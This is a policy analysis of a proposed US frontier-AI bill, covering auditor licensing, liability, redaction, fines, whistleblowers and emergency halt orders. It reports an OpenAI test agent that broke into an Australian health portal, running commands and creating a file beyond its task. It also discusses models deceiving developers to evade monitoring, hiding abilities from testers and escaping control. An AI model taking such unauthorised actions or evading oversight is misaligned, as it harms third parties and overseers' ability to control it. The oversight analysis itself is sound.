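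The rates are still high enough to be a warning. Thomson Reuters gives 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021, 26% in both 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024 for the four largest firms together. The PCAOB reported 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024 for all the firms it inspected. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* gives 35% for inspected audits in a worldwide survey of regulators that year. Financial auditors have had detailed standards and professional exams for generations. The first IVOs will have neither, so it would be surprising if they did better.

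In 2025 the rate for the four largest American firms dropped to 8%, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026). The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, sees the decline as meaningful progress in its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of such a shift happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The shift could reflect better audits, or a change in how the board inspects or how strict it wants to be. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the board and its inspection programme were mostly new. An inspectorate can therefore become lenient too, although critics could raise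 the question here only because the board publishes its figures.

The board also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private at first and publishes them if the firm doesn't fix the problems within 12 months. In March, the PCAOB (2026) released more of an earlier inspection report for this reason. The threat of publication gives firms a reason to improve, and it gives the regulator an option between doing nothing and closing the firm.

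The FRONTIER Act has no programme for inspecting IVOs. Instead, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, must report each year on the market for IVOs. The report must cover how many there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others from entering, and how independent they are of the AI industry. It must also recommend ways to protect that independence. GAO could report, for example, that all the IVOs depend on two clients, but it is not required to check whether the evidence in an IVO's files supported its conclusion.

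The Under Secretary could probably start such inspections without a new law. The bill makes the office responsible for overseeing IVOs and lets it obtain their unredacted reports and supporting materials on request. Inspectors could choose a few assessments a year, read the files and publish the failure rate for each IVO. But the bill authorises no money for this, and inspectors who can judge an AI safety assessment would be expensive.

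### False reports and lawsuits

The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in a report but sets no fine for doing so, since the civil penalties in the same section apply to developers. An IVO that lied could lose its licence for breaking its duties. The Attorney General might also seek an injunction, although the injunction clause comes under a heading about developers' violations.

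Outside the Act, a general federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the government, punishable by up to five years in prison. IVOs send their reports to the Under Secretary, so prosecutors could use that law against an IVO that lied in a report. It wouldn't apply to an IVO that was only careless.

Victims of a catastrophe would have little recourse against the IVO either. An IVO that held a licence when it assessed a model would be immune from federal and state lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving that model. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by *wilful misconduct*, a term the bill takes from a law protecting the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Wilful misconduct means that the IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew that it had no legal or factual justification,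 and disregarded a risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

The victim must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. The IVO can also ask the court to dismiss the case before it has to hand over any documents, so a victim may need proof of wrongdoing before seeing the files that would contain it. An IVO that followed the Act and the Under Secretary's rules can't be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

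If an IVO skimmed a developer's records and didn't notice that the developer had skipped its tests for biological weapons, the IVO would be immune even if thousands of people died. If an IVO took a bribe to approve a model, and the model then carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property without hurting anyone, the property's owners couldn't sue the IVO.

The argument for immunity is that few organisations would become IVOs without it. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff couldn't pay a claim for billions of dollars and probably couldn't insure against one. A large accounting firm might decide that the fees weren't worth the risk. An IVO also doesn't build or control the model, and the immunity doesn't stop victims from suing the developer.

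Auditors are ordinarily careful partly because they fear being sued, and the insurers who cover them have their own reasons to check the quality of their work. The bill removes these pressures without adding fines or inspections, while the IVO still has to please a client.

The immunity is also limited to losses from a catastrophe, so a developer that lost sales because of an unfavourable report could still try to sue the IVO for negligence or breach of contract. An IVO with doubts about a model would risk a lawsuit if it rejected the safeguards but face little risk if it approved them. The developer could agree in its contract not to sue, but the bill doesn't require this.

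Congress could attract entrants with less protection. It could make IVOs liable for gross negligence up to a cap, such as ten times the annual fee, and require them to carry insurance for that amount. An IVO earning $20 million a year from a client would then risk at most $200 million, a serious loss but one that might be insurable. The same clause could protect IVOs from developers' lawsuits over findings made in good faith.

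### Two California proposals

Two California bills introduced in 2025 were also meant to create a market for AI auditors. One of them, State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which Fathom supported, proposed that the state authorise private bodies to certify AI models. Certification was to be voluntary, and early versions of the bill gave certified developers some legal protection if their models injured people. The FRONTIER Act requires verification and protects the verifier, not the developer. This is better for victims, because they can still sue the developer. It also gives developers less reason to look for a friendly verifier than if its approval helped them in court.

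AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency before doing audits required by state law, and that the public have a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment is much weaker than a licence, because the agency wouldn't approve an auditor's methods, but it would still be a useful addition to the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't require compliance auditors to be licensed or registered. The Act sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, but not one specifically for employees who see an audit firm altering its findings.

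### Government auditors

The government auditors that Senate negotiators discussed in September wouldn't depend on a developer for their next contract. They could also compare all the leading companies and use classified information about threats. Congress wouldn't have to worry about how much power it may delegate to private bodies.

Government inspection can also fail. Gujarat's High Court created the private audit system because the state's inspections seemed not to be working. Federal salaries are far below what AI companies pay, so an audit office could struggle to hire people and then lose them to the companies they had been auditing. An administration could also tell its auditors to be lenient with a favoured company or to harass a critic. A private IVO with several clients is less exposed to this pressure, although the Under Secretary controls its licence.

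The two approaches can work together. Private IVOs could do most of the assessments, and a small team of officials could repeat some of their tests and inspect their files. The team would need far fewer people than a government office that audited every developer itself, and it could use the shared testing methods that King wants CAISI to develop.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Nobody knows how many people could do this work, and the United States has no official register of them. The recent arrangements inside OpenAI and Anthropic suggest the number is small. Both companies are relying on METR, and teams of six are covering only part of what an IVO would have to do.

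If eight developers qualified as very large and each needed 20 specialists all year, the IVOs would have to find 160 people, competing with AI companies that want the same skills and can pay more. Developers in the tier below and companies covered by Illinois's audit requirement would also need compliance auditors.

The shortage should be less severe for some parts of the job, because accounting and security firms already employ many people who can check records, interview staff and test who has access to a system. It is harder to find people who can judge whether a model is hiding an ability or whether a safeguard would stop an expert attacker. Steady fees would help train more of them, and subcontracting would let several IVOs share the ones who exist.

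The bill delays the duty to retain an IVO until one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement", or until 90 days after a developer enters the top tier if that is later. But licensing a single IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for every developer. If no other IVO had obtained a licence by the end of that year, most of the developers would be breaking the law with no way to comply, and the one IVO could charge almost anything.

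The opposite and more serious problem is that the duty would never begin if the Under Secretary never licensed anyone. An administration that disliked the law could block it by rejecting every plan as inadequate "to ensure" safety, or by working slowly. Congress could instead start the duty once the licensed IVOs have the capacity to take on all the very large developers, and set a final date after which government auditors would assess any developer that still had no IVO.

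## From an adverse finding to a penalty

Suppose a very large developer hires an IVO, which finds the company's safeguards against biological misuse inadequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, this finding starts a series of deadlines, nearly all for documents.

### The first thirty days

The IVO must send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections. Within another seven days, the IVO must give the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. By day 30, the developer must file a post-assessment report with the Under Secretary that summarises the main findings and includes this opinion. It must also publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the IVO's report by that day.

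The U.S. House text sets a faster schedule for supplemental reports. An IVO must send one within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that its recommended corrections would no longer be enough, or that something in the company's post-assessment report is inaccurate or misleading. The table gives the latest day for each step, counted from the day the developer receives the report.

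| Step | Ordinary report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer answers the IVO | Day 14 | Day 7 |
| IVO gives its opinion of the answer | Day 21 | Day 14 |
| Developer files with the Under Secretary | Day 30 | Day 21 |
| Developer publishes the report | Day 30, with redactions | No duty to publish |

If a company promised a correction to win a favourable opinion and then didn't make it, an IVO that found out would have to tell the Under Secretary within a week. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check whether the company had made its corrections.

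The public learns much less, because a company doesn't have to publish its answer to the IVO or the IVO's opinion of that answer. Readers would know that the IVO had found a weakness but not whether the company planned to fix it. Supplemental reports can stay private too. If an IVO approved a developer's safeguards in March and withdrew its approval in April, the March report could stay on the company's website, uncorrected, until the next half-yearly report, perhaps in October. Congress could prevent this by applying the day-30 publication rule to the IVO's opinions and supplemental reports.

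### What the company may black out

The developer redacts the IVO's report. It may remove information only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety, national security or personal privacy, and it must describe and justify what it removes.

Most of a safety assessment is about risk-prevention mechanisms, so that ground could cover much of it. Sometimes the company would be right to use it. If an IVO found that a filter fails whenever a user writes a request in a certain code, publishing the code would help attackers. The company could still publish the conclusion that the filter is inadequate, and the required summary of findings should make that conclusion hard to leave out.

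The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide, and may read the full report in private first. Journalists and researchers can't ask for a review, and they can't get the report through a freedom of information request because the bill exempts the IVOs' reports and supporting materials from disclosure. A state attorney general would usually have to challenge a redaction without seeing the redacted text.

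The redaction rules for compliance audits are looser. A developer can redact the audit report on similar grounds, but the bill doesn't limit redactions to what is reasonably necessary or provide a way to challenge them. The Under Secretary receives an unredacted copy. Only the US Attorney General and the participating state attorneys general can sue, and they have a right only to the redacted copy. The Under Secretary may issue redaction standards for both kinds of report, and could use them to limit redactions in both to what is reasonably necessary.

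### Refusing a correction

Suppose the IVO recommends a filter that would block questions about engineering pathogens. On day 14, the company replies that it has considered the filter and won't install it. On day 21, the IVO gives its opinion that this response is inadequate. On day 30, the company accurately reports the dispute to the Under Secretary and publishes the IVO's report. The company has met every deadline and can keep selling the model. If it had installed the filter but filed its paperwork on day 31, it would have risked a fine.

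Section 5(p) of the bill lists the verification duties that a developer can be fined for breaching: retaining an IVO, giving it access, answering its reports, obtaining extra assessments when the Under Secretary orders them, and publishing the results. A developer can also be fined for a material misrepresentation or omission in a post-assessment report. Nothing on the list requires a developer to achieve acceptable mitigation or to adopt a recommended correction.

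The list also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It includes subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and requires nothing of developers. It omits subsection (l), which requires developers to keep assessment records for five years, and subsection (n), which requires them to show officials the unredacted report. A developer that destroyed the records would therefore face no fine under this clause, although the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction.

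A government lawyer who wanted to force the company to install the filter would have three arguments, none of them strong:

- The company must describe the actions it will take "to implement the corrective actions", which might imply that it has to take some. But the bill requires a description, and a company that plans to do nothing can describe that truthfully.
- The Under Secretary's licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Those rules are about IVOs, however, so the phrase most naturally refers to an IVO's failings.
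- A developer must comply with its own safety framework, and the Under Secretary could require every framework to include a promise to adopt the IVO's corrections. Breaking that promise would then be a violation.

The framework argument is the most promising, but it depends on whether the government can enforce its minimum requirements for frameworks, which the bill leaves unclear. The sponsors evidently meant those requirements to be enforceable. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the frameworks that developers must write as "conforming to the Sec. 3 minimum requirements", but the corresponding part of the bill omits those words.

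Even Fathom, which supports the bill, wants this gap closed. Its "priority improvement" is to give the government more ways to make companies fix identified weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". ARI objects more broadly that developers would decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model justify the danger. For the largest companies, an IVO would weigh the benefits and risks independently, but the company could ignore its conclusion unless the danger was imminent.

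An adverse report would still put some pressure on the company. Its customers, insurers and investors could read that a licensed assessor had found the safeguards inadequate. If the model later contributed to a catastrophe, the victims could use the report as evidence that the company knew of the weakness. These pressures would probably persuade a company to fix its safeguards if it needs the trust of hospitals or banks. They would matter less to a company racing a rival to build a much more capable model, especially if it expected investors to reward it for winning.

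An IVO's recommendations arguably shouldn't be binding, because the IVO might be wrong or the company's engineers might know a better solution. The bill already allows for other solutions, since the IVO's second opinion is about whether the company's actions are adequate, whatever the IVO first recommended. Congress could therefore let the Under Secretary order a correction only after the IVO has rejected the company's alternative, and let the company appeal to a court. The European Commission has a similar power under the EU's AI Act. If its evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk across the EU, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

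### Reporting an incident

Every frontier developer, including those too small to need an auditor, must report a *critical safety incident* to the Under Secretary. The bill defines four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

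The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The report to the Under Secretary must give the date, explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident, and state whether it involved internal use.

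A break-in in Australia shows why the definition matters. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found that it could run instructions on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files,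 and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes the non-public data the agent saw as aggregate statistics and internal file names.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. The company told Services Australia on 10 September, by emailing an address for security tips from the public, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, called both the delay and the way OpenAI reported the break-in unacceptable.

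Assuming the agent ran on a frontier model, the FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report this incident only if it counted as a "loss of control", a term the bill doesn't define. Nobody touched the model's weights, no catastrophe occurred, and none of these accounts describes the agent deceiving OpenAI.

OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", and it apparently didn't notice this one for weeks. On a broad reading, that is a loss of control, because a company that doesn't know its agent is breaking into a foreign government's server isn't controlling it in any ordinary sense. But OpenAI could also argue that the model stayed on the company's computers, pursued the task it had received, and would have stopped if anyone had told it to. On this narrower reading, a developer loses control only when it can no longer shut the model down. The broad reading is better, because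 the narrow one would delay a report to the government until nobody could shut the model down, which is too late. Still, a company's lawyers would have good reason to prefer the narrow reading, and OpenAI could have adopted it in good faith.

On the broad reading, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August at the latest, 72 hours after 12 August, the date by which its team had documented the break-in. If it had waited until 10 September, when it emailed Australia, the report would have been 26 days late and the maximum fine would have been $26 million. The 54 days between the break-in and 12 August might not have counted, because the deadline runs from when the developer learns the facts. The bill does not expressly require developers to search their logs, so a developer that monitors its agents carefully will have more to report, and more deadlines it could miss, than one that rarely looks.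 The Under Secretary could reduce this disadvantage by including a minimum standard for monitoring internal agents in the framework requirements.

Even a prompt report might not have helped Australia. The developer reports to the Under Secretary, and neither has to tell the owner of the hacked system. Services Australia needed to know most urgently, because its server had a flaw that anyone else could have used. Congress could add a fifth kind of incident, in which a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers, and require the developer to notify the owner directly. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting, but they don't say how.

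An incident report is also useful only if the agency that receives it handles it competently. Services Australia didn't notice OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, initially rated the impact as low, and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in four days later. The bill would require the Under Secretary to review every incident report from a developer, but it sets no deadline.

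### What a violation costs

A developer that breaks the Act's rules on frameworks, audits or reporting faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Each day a violation continues counts as a new violation. The same maximum applies to breaches of the verification duties in section 5(p). The penalty for failing to register, filing false registration information or paying the fee late is $10,000 a day, so a company that never registered would owe $3.65 million a year. The maximum for defying an emergency order is $10 million.

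These amounts don't depend on the size of the company. The June draft already had the limit of $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The EU's AI Act instead lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares the two maximums for a company at the revenue threshold of the Act's top tier, an imaginary mid-sized company, and Alphabet, which reported about $350 billion in revenue for 2024.

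| Company | Revenue per day | $1 million as a share of that | 3% of annual revenue | Days of US fines to reach 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier threshold ($5 billion over three years) | $4.6 million | 22% | $50 million | 50 |
| Imaginary company ($36.5 billion a year) | $100 million | 1% | $1.1 billion | 1,095 |
| Alphabet in 2024 | $960 million | 0.1% | $10.5 billion | 10,500 |

A single year-long violation could cost a company with less than about $12 billion in annual revenue more under the American bill than under the European law. Alphabet would have to break one rule for almost 29 years before its maximum American fine matched the European one. Both columns of fines are upper limits, and a court or the Commission could impose much less. Prosecutors could allege several violations at once, which would multiply the American figure.

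Whether a fine deters a company depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to get caught. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in 1968. In its simplest form, a company that cares only about money will obey if

p × F > G

where *p* is the probability that it will be caught and fined, *F* is the fine, and *G* is the gain from the violation.

Suppose the imaginary company in the table promises in its framework to let outsiders test each new model for 30 days before release. It expects its next model to earn $10 million a day in profit, so it would gain $300 million by skipping the tests and releasing the model 30 days early. If a court treats this as one violation lasting 30 days, the maximum fine is $30 million. The company would come out $270 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught.

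The government could argue that the violation continues until someone runs the tests. The maximum fine after a year would then be $365 million, and the company would comply if it thought the chance of a full fine was above about 82%. With the European maximum of $1.1 billion, a 27% chance would be enough.

The fine works much better against missing paperwork. Suppose a company could save $200,000 in staff time by filing its post-assessment report ten days late. The Under Secretary knows the due date and would notice immediately, so the company would risk a fine of up to $10 million to save $200,000. The bill's penalties are therefore large enough to make companies file reports on time, but too small to stop a rich company from breaking a safety promise that delays an important product.

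The Attorney General can also seek an injunction, which adds to the deterrent effect of fines because a company that disobeys a court order faces further penalties and considerable bad publicity. In the example, though, a court would have to issue the injunction within 30 days of the company's decision to skip the tests, so the government would need to learn of that decision almost immediately.

Congress could raise the maximum to a percentage of revenue, as the EU does, or tie it to the profit from the violation. Federal criminal law already lets courts fine an offender up to twice the gain from a crime. The same rule would allow a fine of $600 million here, enough to deter the company if its chance of being caught was above 50%. A limit based on gain would also avoid exposing a company to a ruinous fine for a minor violation, such as filing a form late.

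### Who may sue

Any of these fines requires a lawsuit by the US Attorney General or by a state attorney general who has opted in to receive reports under the Act. The Under Secretary can't impose them, and members of the public can't sue under the Act. An IVO may refer a violation to the federal government and the participating states, but is required to only when it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

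Before suing, a state attorney general must normally send the complaint to the US Attorney General, who may join the case. If the federal government has already sued a company over a violation, no state can sue over the same violation until that case ends. If the state sued first, the state's case stops when the federal case begins and can resume only if a court dismisses the federal case "without a binding resolution on the merits".

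State attorneys general would be most useful when the federal government did nothing. The Trump administration, which has shown little enthusiasm for binding rules, will control the Justice Department until January 2029, but a state could sue without its permission. Democrats won the attorney general's office in five more states in November, including Texas and Ohio, according to Lau and colleagues, so more states may be willing to sue. A company might fairly complain that fifty attorneys general could each interpret the law differently. The federal government's right to join or take over a case is a reasonable answer.

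But federal officials could also use their priority to protect a company. Suppose California sues a developer for $200 million. The Justice Department could stop that case by filing its own over the same violations, then settle for $1 million. If the court entered the settlement as a final judgment, California probably couldn't resume its case. Congress could prevent this by letting the state object to the settlement and requiring the judge to find that it is fair.

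An administration might be able to keep the states out altogether by not issuing regulations. State attorneys general opt in "pursuant to the regulations" of the Under Secretary, which the bill permits but doesn't require. Without them, a state would have to persuade a court that it could opt in by letter. Congress could avoid that dispute by letting a state opt in by notifying the Under Secretary, whether or not regulations exist.

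States would also start with less information. They would receive incident reports, quarterly summaries of internal risk and the audit results, but the bill gives them no right to see the unredacted reports and records that federal officials can demand. A state would have to sue first and then ask the court to order the company to produce them. It could easily prosecute a violation visible in the published documents, such as a missing audit, but it might never learn of a skipped test unless an IVO or an employee mentioned it.

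### The employee who knows

In the example of the skipped tests, several people at the company would know within a day what had happened. The bill doesn't protect them if they report it.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that section 113 of the June draft would have barred retaliation against employees and independent contractors who provided information about violations of any federal law on the development, deployment or operation of AI. The draft drew on an AI whistleblower bill that Obernolte had sponsored, so he presumably doesn't oppose the idea. The protection may have been left out when the sponsors divided the draft into separate bills. If so, it could still pass in another bill, but until it did, employees would have to rely on whatever other laws covered them.

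The July bill has one channel an employee could use, which lets any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident. But skipping a promised test or hiding a record from an auditor is not a critical safety incident. The Under Secretary must review incident reports from developers but may ignore those from the public. The bill also would not stop an employer that guessed who had sent a report from firing that person.

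Under the deterrence condition, this omission raises the fine needed to deter violations. If a hidden violation has a 10% chance of coming to light, the fine must be more than ten times the gain. If protected employees raise that chance to 40%, the fine need only be more than two and a half times the gain. Since the bill's fines can't grow with the gain, increasing the chance of detection is especially valuable, and it costs the government little.

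Some reports would be mistaken, and a disgruntled employee could file one to harass a manager. The usual safeguard is to protect only those who reasonably believe what they report. A stronger law would also pay informants. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. AI researchers may own shares worth far more than such a reward, particularly if the penalty is small, so protection from dismissal and from losing those shares would probably matter more to them.

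### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023, and the city's experience shows how an audit law can fail after it passes. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Vilda Vera Mayuga, who headed the department in June 2025, told the city council that employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and that they must make information about the audit public (Mayuga, 2025, *Advocacy Testimony Impact of Automation Intro 1066*).

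For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 may not all have broken the law. Some presumably didn't use the tools it covers, and an employer can decide that its tool falls outside the law because a human makes the real decision. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, since neither publishes a report.

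The city rarely tried to find out which was which. The state comptroller examined its enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller criticised the department for mishandling complaints and conducting inaccurate compliance reviews. Among 32 companies, the comptroller's team found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a summary of the comptroller's findings that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Applicants often didn't know that software was screening them, so they had no reason to complain.

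The fines were also small, at most $1,500 per violation. Because detection was unlikely and the penalty was low, an employer unsure whether the law applied had little financial reason to pay for an audit.

The FRONTIER Act should do better than New York's law at getting companies to publish their audits. New York's law covers thousands of employers, whereas the Act's upper tiers would contain few companies, most of them famous. The Under Secretary would publish a list of registered large developers, so anyone could check whether each had posted its annual audit. The fines for a missing report are also big enough to matter.

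The resemblance to New York is closer where a developer decides whether a rule applies to it. The developer judges, at least at first, whether a change to a model is a substantial modification and whether an event like the Medicare break-in is a loss of control. If it decides not, it publishes or reports nothing, and officials can't tell whether it decided carefully or never considered the question. Congress could require developers to record each such decision and the reasons for it. The compliance auditor could then read the record every year and include any doubtful decisions in its report.

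## The power to halt a model

A fine comes too late if a model is about to cause a catastrophe, so Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an *emergency order*. The order can suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model, the model's release, or its use inside the company. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the Act essentially a visibility bill with "a big stick attached". The Secretary can issue these orders to any frontier developer, including those too small to need an auditor.

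### From a warning to a final order

An IVO that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The Secretary can also act without a referral, for example after an incident report or a warning from an intelligence agency.

The first order is *provisional*. Under the U.S. House text, the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists, and the order takes effect when the company receives it. The Secretary must normally first notify the company and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and, promptly after issuing the order, give the company a chance to fix the problem.

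The company then has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the application to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary must show the company all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it, a standard the bill doesn't define. The Secretary can choose a hearing officer to run the hearing, but the department that issued the order is still the one reviewing it.

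A *final* order requires a full written finding, with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding each time based on the current facts.

Every order must state the conditions for ending it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The Secretary must rescind the order once those conditions are met or the risk is no longer imminent. A company can apply to have the order rescinded at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

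Suppose an IVO concludes that a company's new model can guide almost anyone through making a pathogen, and that a trick for getting past its filter is spreading online. The company waits until the last day to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO reaches its conclusion |
| 4 March | Last day for the IVO to tell the Secretary |
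| 6 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order without notice |
| 9 March | Last day for the Secretary to send the order to Congress |
| 16 March | The company applies for a hearing |
| 15 April | The Secretary rules against the company |
| 18 April | The Secretary issues a final order, and the company can now go to court |
| 20 April | The provisional order would have lapsed by this date, 45 days after service |
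| 17 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| 15 October | The first renewal lapses |

The bill allows a final order only while the provisional order is in force, so after ruling on 15 April, the Secretary has five days to issue one. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. If officials finished the written finding on 21 April, the company could put the model back online and the Secretary might have no way to stop it.

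The deadline rightly prevents a slow department from keeping a model off the market on preliminary evidence. But a dangerous model shouldn't return just because the department is a few days late. Congress could let a judge extend a provisional order once, for up to two weeks.

The bill also requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before making a finding, using any relevant methods the Secretary has published. It doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, so a Secretary who published none could halt a model without a technical assessment. Congress could set a deadline for publishing the methods.

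### When a judge can step in

In the example, the company has to wait 43 days before it can ask a court to review the order in the ordinary way. If the model had been earning $10 million a day in profit, the company would have lost $430 million by then. The bill offers no compensation if the order turns out to be wrong.

The only exception is for a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. If a Secretary halted a model to punish a company whose chief executive had criticised the president, the company would be challenging how the Secretary had used the law. A court might therefore decide that the exception didn't apply and make the company wait for a final order.

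After a final order, the company can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn an order that is unlawful or "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". In practice, the judge checks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, and may have to uphold an order even if they would have decided differently. The losing side has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for the capital.

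### Defying an order

A company that disobeys an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. This is ten times the maximum for breaking the Act's audit rules. The Attorney General can also ask the Washington court for an injunction, without the usual proof that the government would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.

For the company in the example, the maximum fine for one continuing violation would only cancel out the profit from keeping the model online. The criminal penalties are a stronger deterrent, because executives would have to serve any prison sentence themselves, whereas a rich company can pay its fines out of revenue. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But prosecutors would need to prove wilfulness beyond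 reasonable doubt, which could be difficult if the company's lawyers had advised that the order didn't cover the model.

### How close the danger must be

The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This does not clearly require the harm itself to be imminent, because a catastrophic risk is only a risk of mass death or damage. A model with a 1% chance each year of contributing to 100,000 deaths arguably presents that risk today, even if the deaths are decades away or never happen.

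On that literal reading, the word "imminent" would barely limit the power, and the Secretary could halt almost any model with a material catastrophic risk. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to weigh a model's benefits, so this would include models whose safeguards an IVO had approved because the benefits outweighed the danger.

On a narrower reading, the catastrophe itself must be close. The rest of the Act supports this reading, since an IVO must refer a model to the Secretary only if its safeguards fail "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", which implies that safeguards can fail without posing one. A court would probably adopt the narrower reading. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, it would not have to defer to the Secretary's interpretation of an ambiguous law.

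The narrower reading leaves many inadequate models out of reach.

| Situation | Could the Secretary issue an order? |
|---|---|
| An agent has escaped its developer's control and begun attacking hospital computers | Yes |
| On Friday, a company will publish the weights of a model that gives expert help with pathogens | Probably, because the danger is impending |
| A filter fails against one known trick, but nobody seems to have used it | Doubtful |
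| A model hides its abilities from testers, with no sign of what it would do with them | Probably not |
| A company rejects the IVO's advice to reduce a 1% yearly risk of a pandemic | Probably not |

Waiting until danger is close before halting a model works reasonably well for an escaped agent, because the harm continues while the model runs and switching it off may end the attack. It works badly for biological weapons, because someone who had learned from a model how to make a pathogen might spend months in a laboratory without the authorities knowing. By the time officials had evidence that an attack was near, the attacker would already have the instructions, so halting the model would achieve little.

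A strict trigger still makes sense because an order can take a company's main product offline for six weeks before a judge reviews it. If any weak safeguard were enough to justify an order, officials would have enormous leverage over every frontier developer.

Creating a milder order with a lower threshold would be better than loosening the definition of "imminent". The Secretary can already issue an order that lets a model operate only with particular safeguards, such as a working filter. Congress could also allow such orders when an IVO has found a developer's safeguards inadequate and the developer hasn't fixed them within 60 days. Because the danger would be less urgent, the developer could have its hearing before the order took effect.

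### Models inside the company

An order can stop a company from training a model or using it internally, which matters because the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own tests. The Secretary can tailor the order to particular people, purposes or channels. For example, it might bar a company's agents from the internet but let safety researchers keep studying the fault on isolated computers. A complete ban could prevent the company from repairing the model.

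Anyone can see whether a public chatbot is offline, but officials would need computer logs or an informant to know whether the company's engineers were still running the model privately. Section 8 creates no power to inspect. The Under Secretary could probably order an IVO to check on a very large developer, but for smaller developers the government would depend on reports from employees, whom the bill doesn't protect from retaliation.

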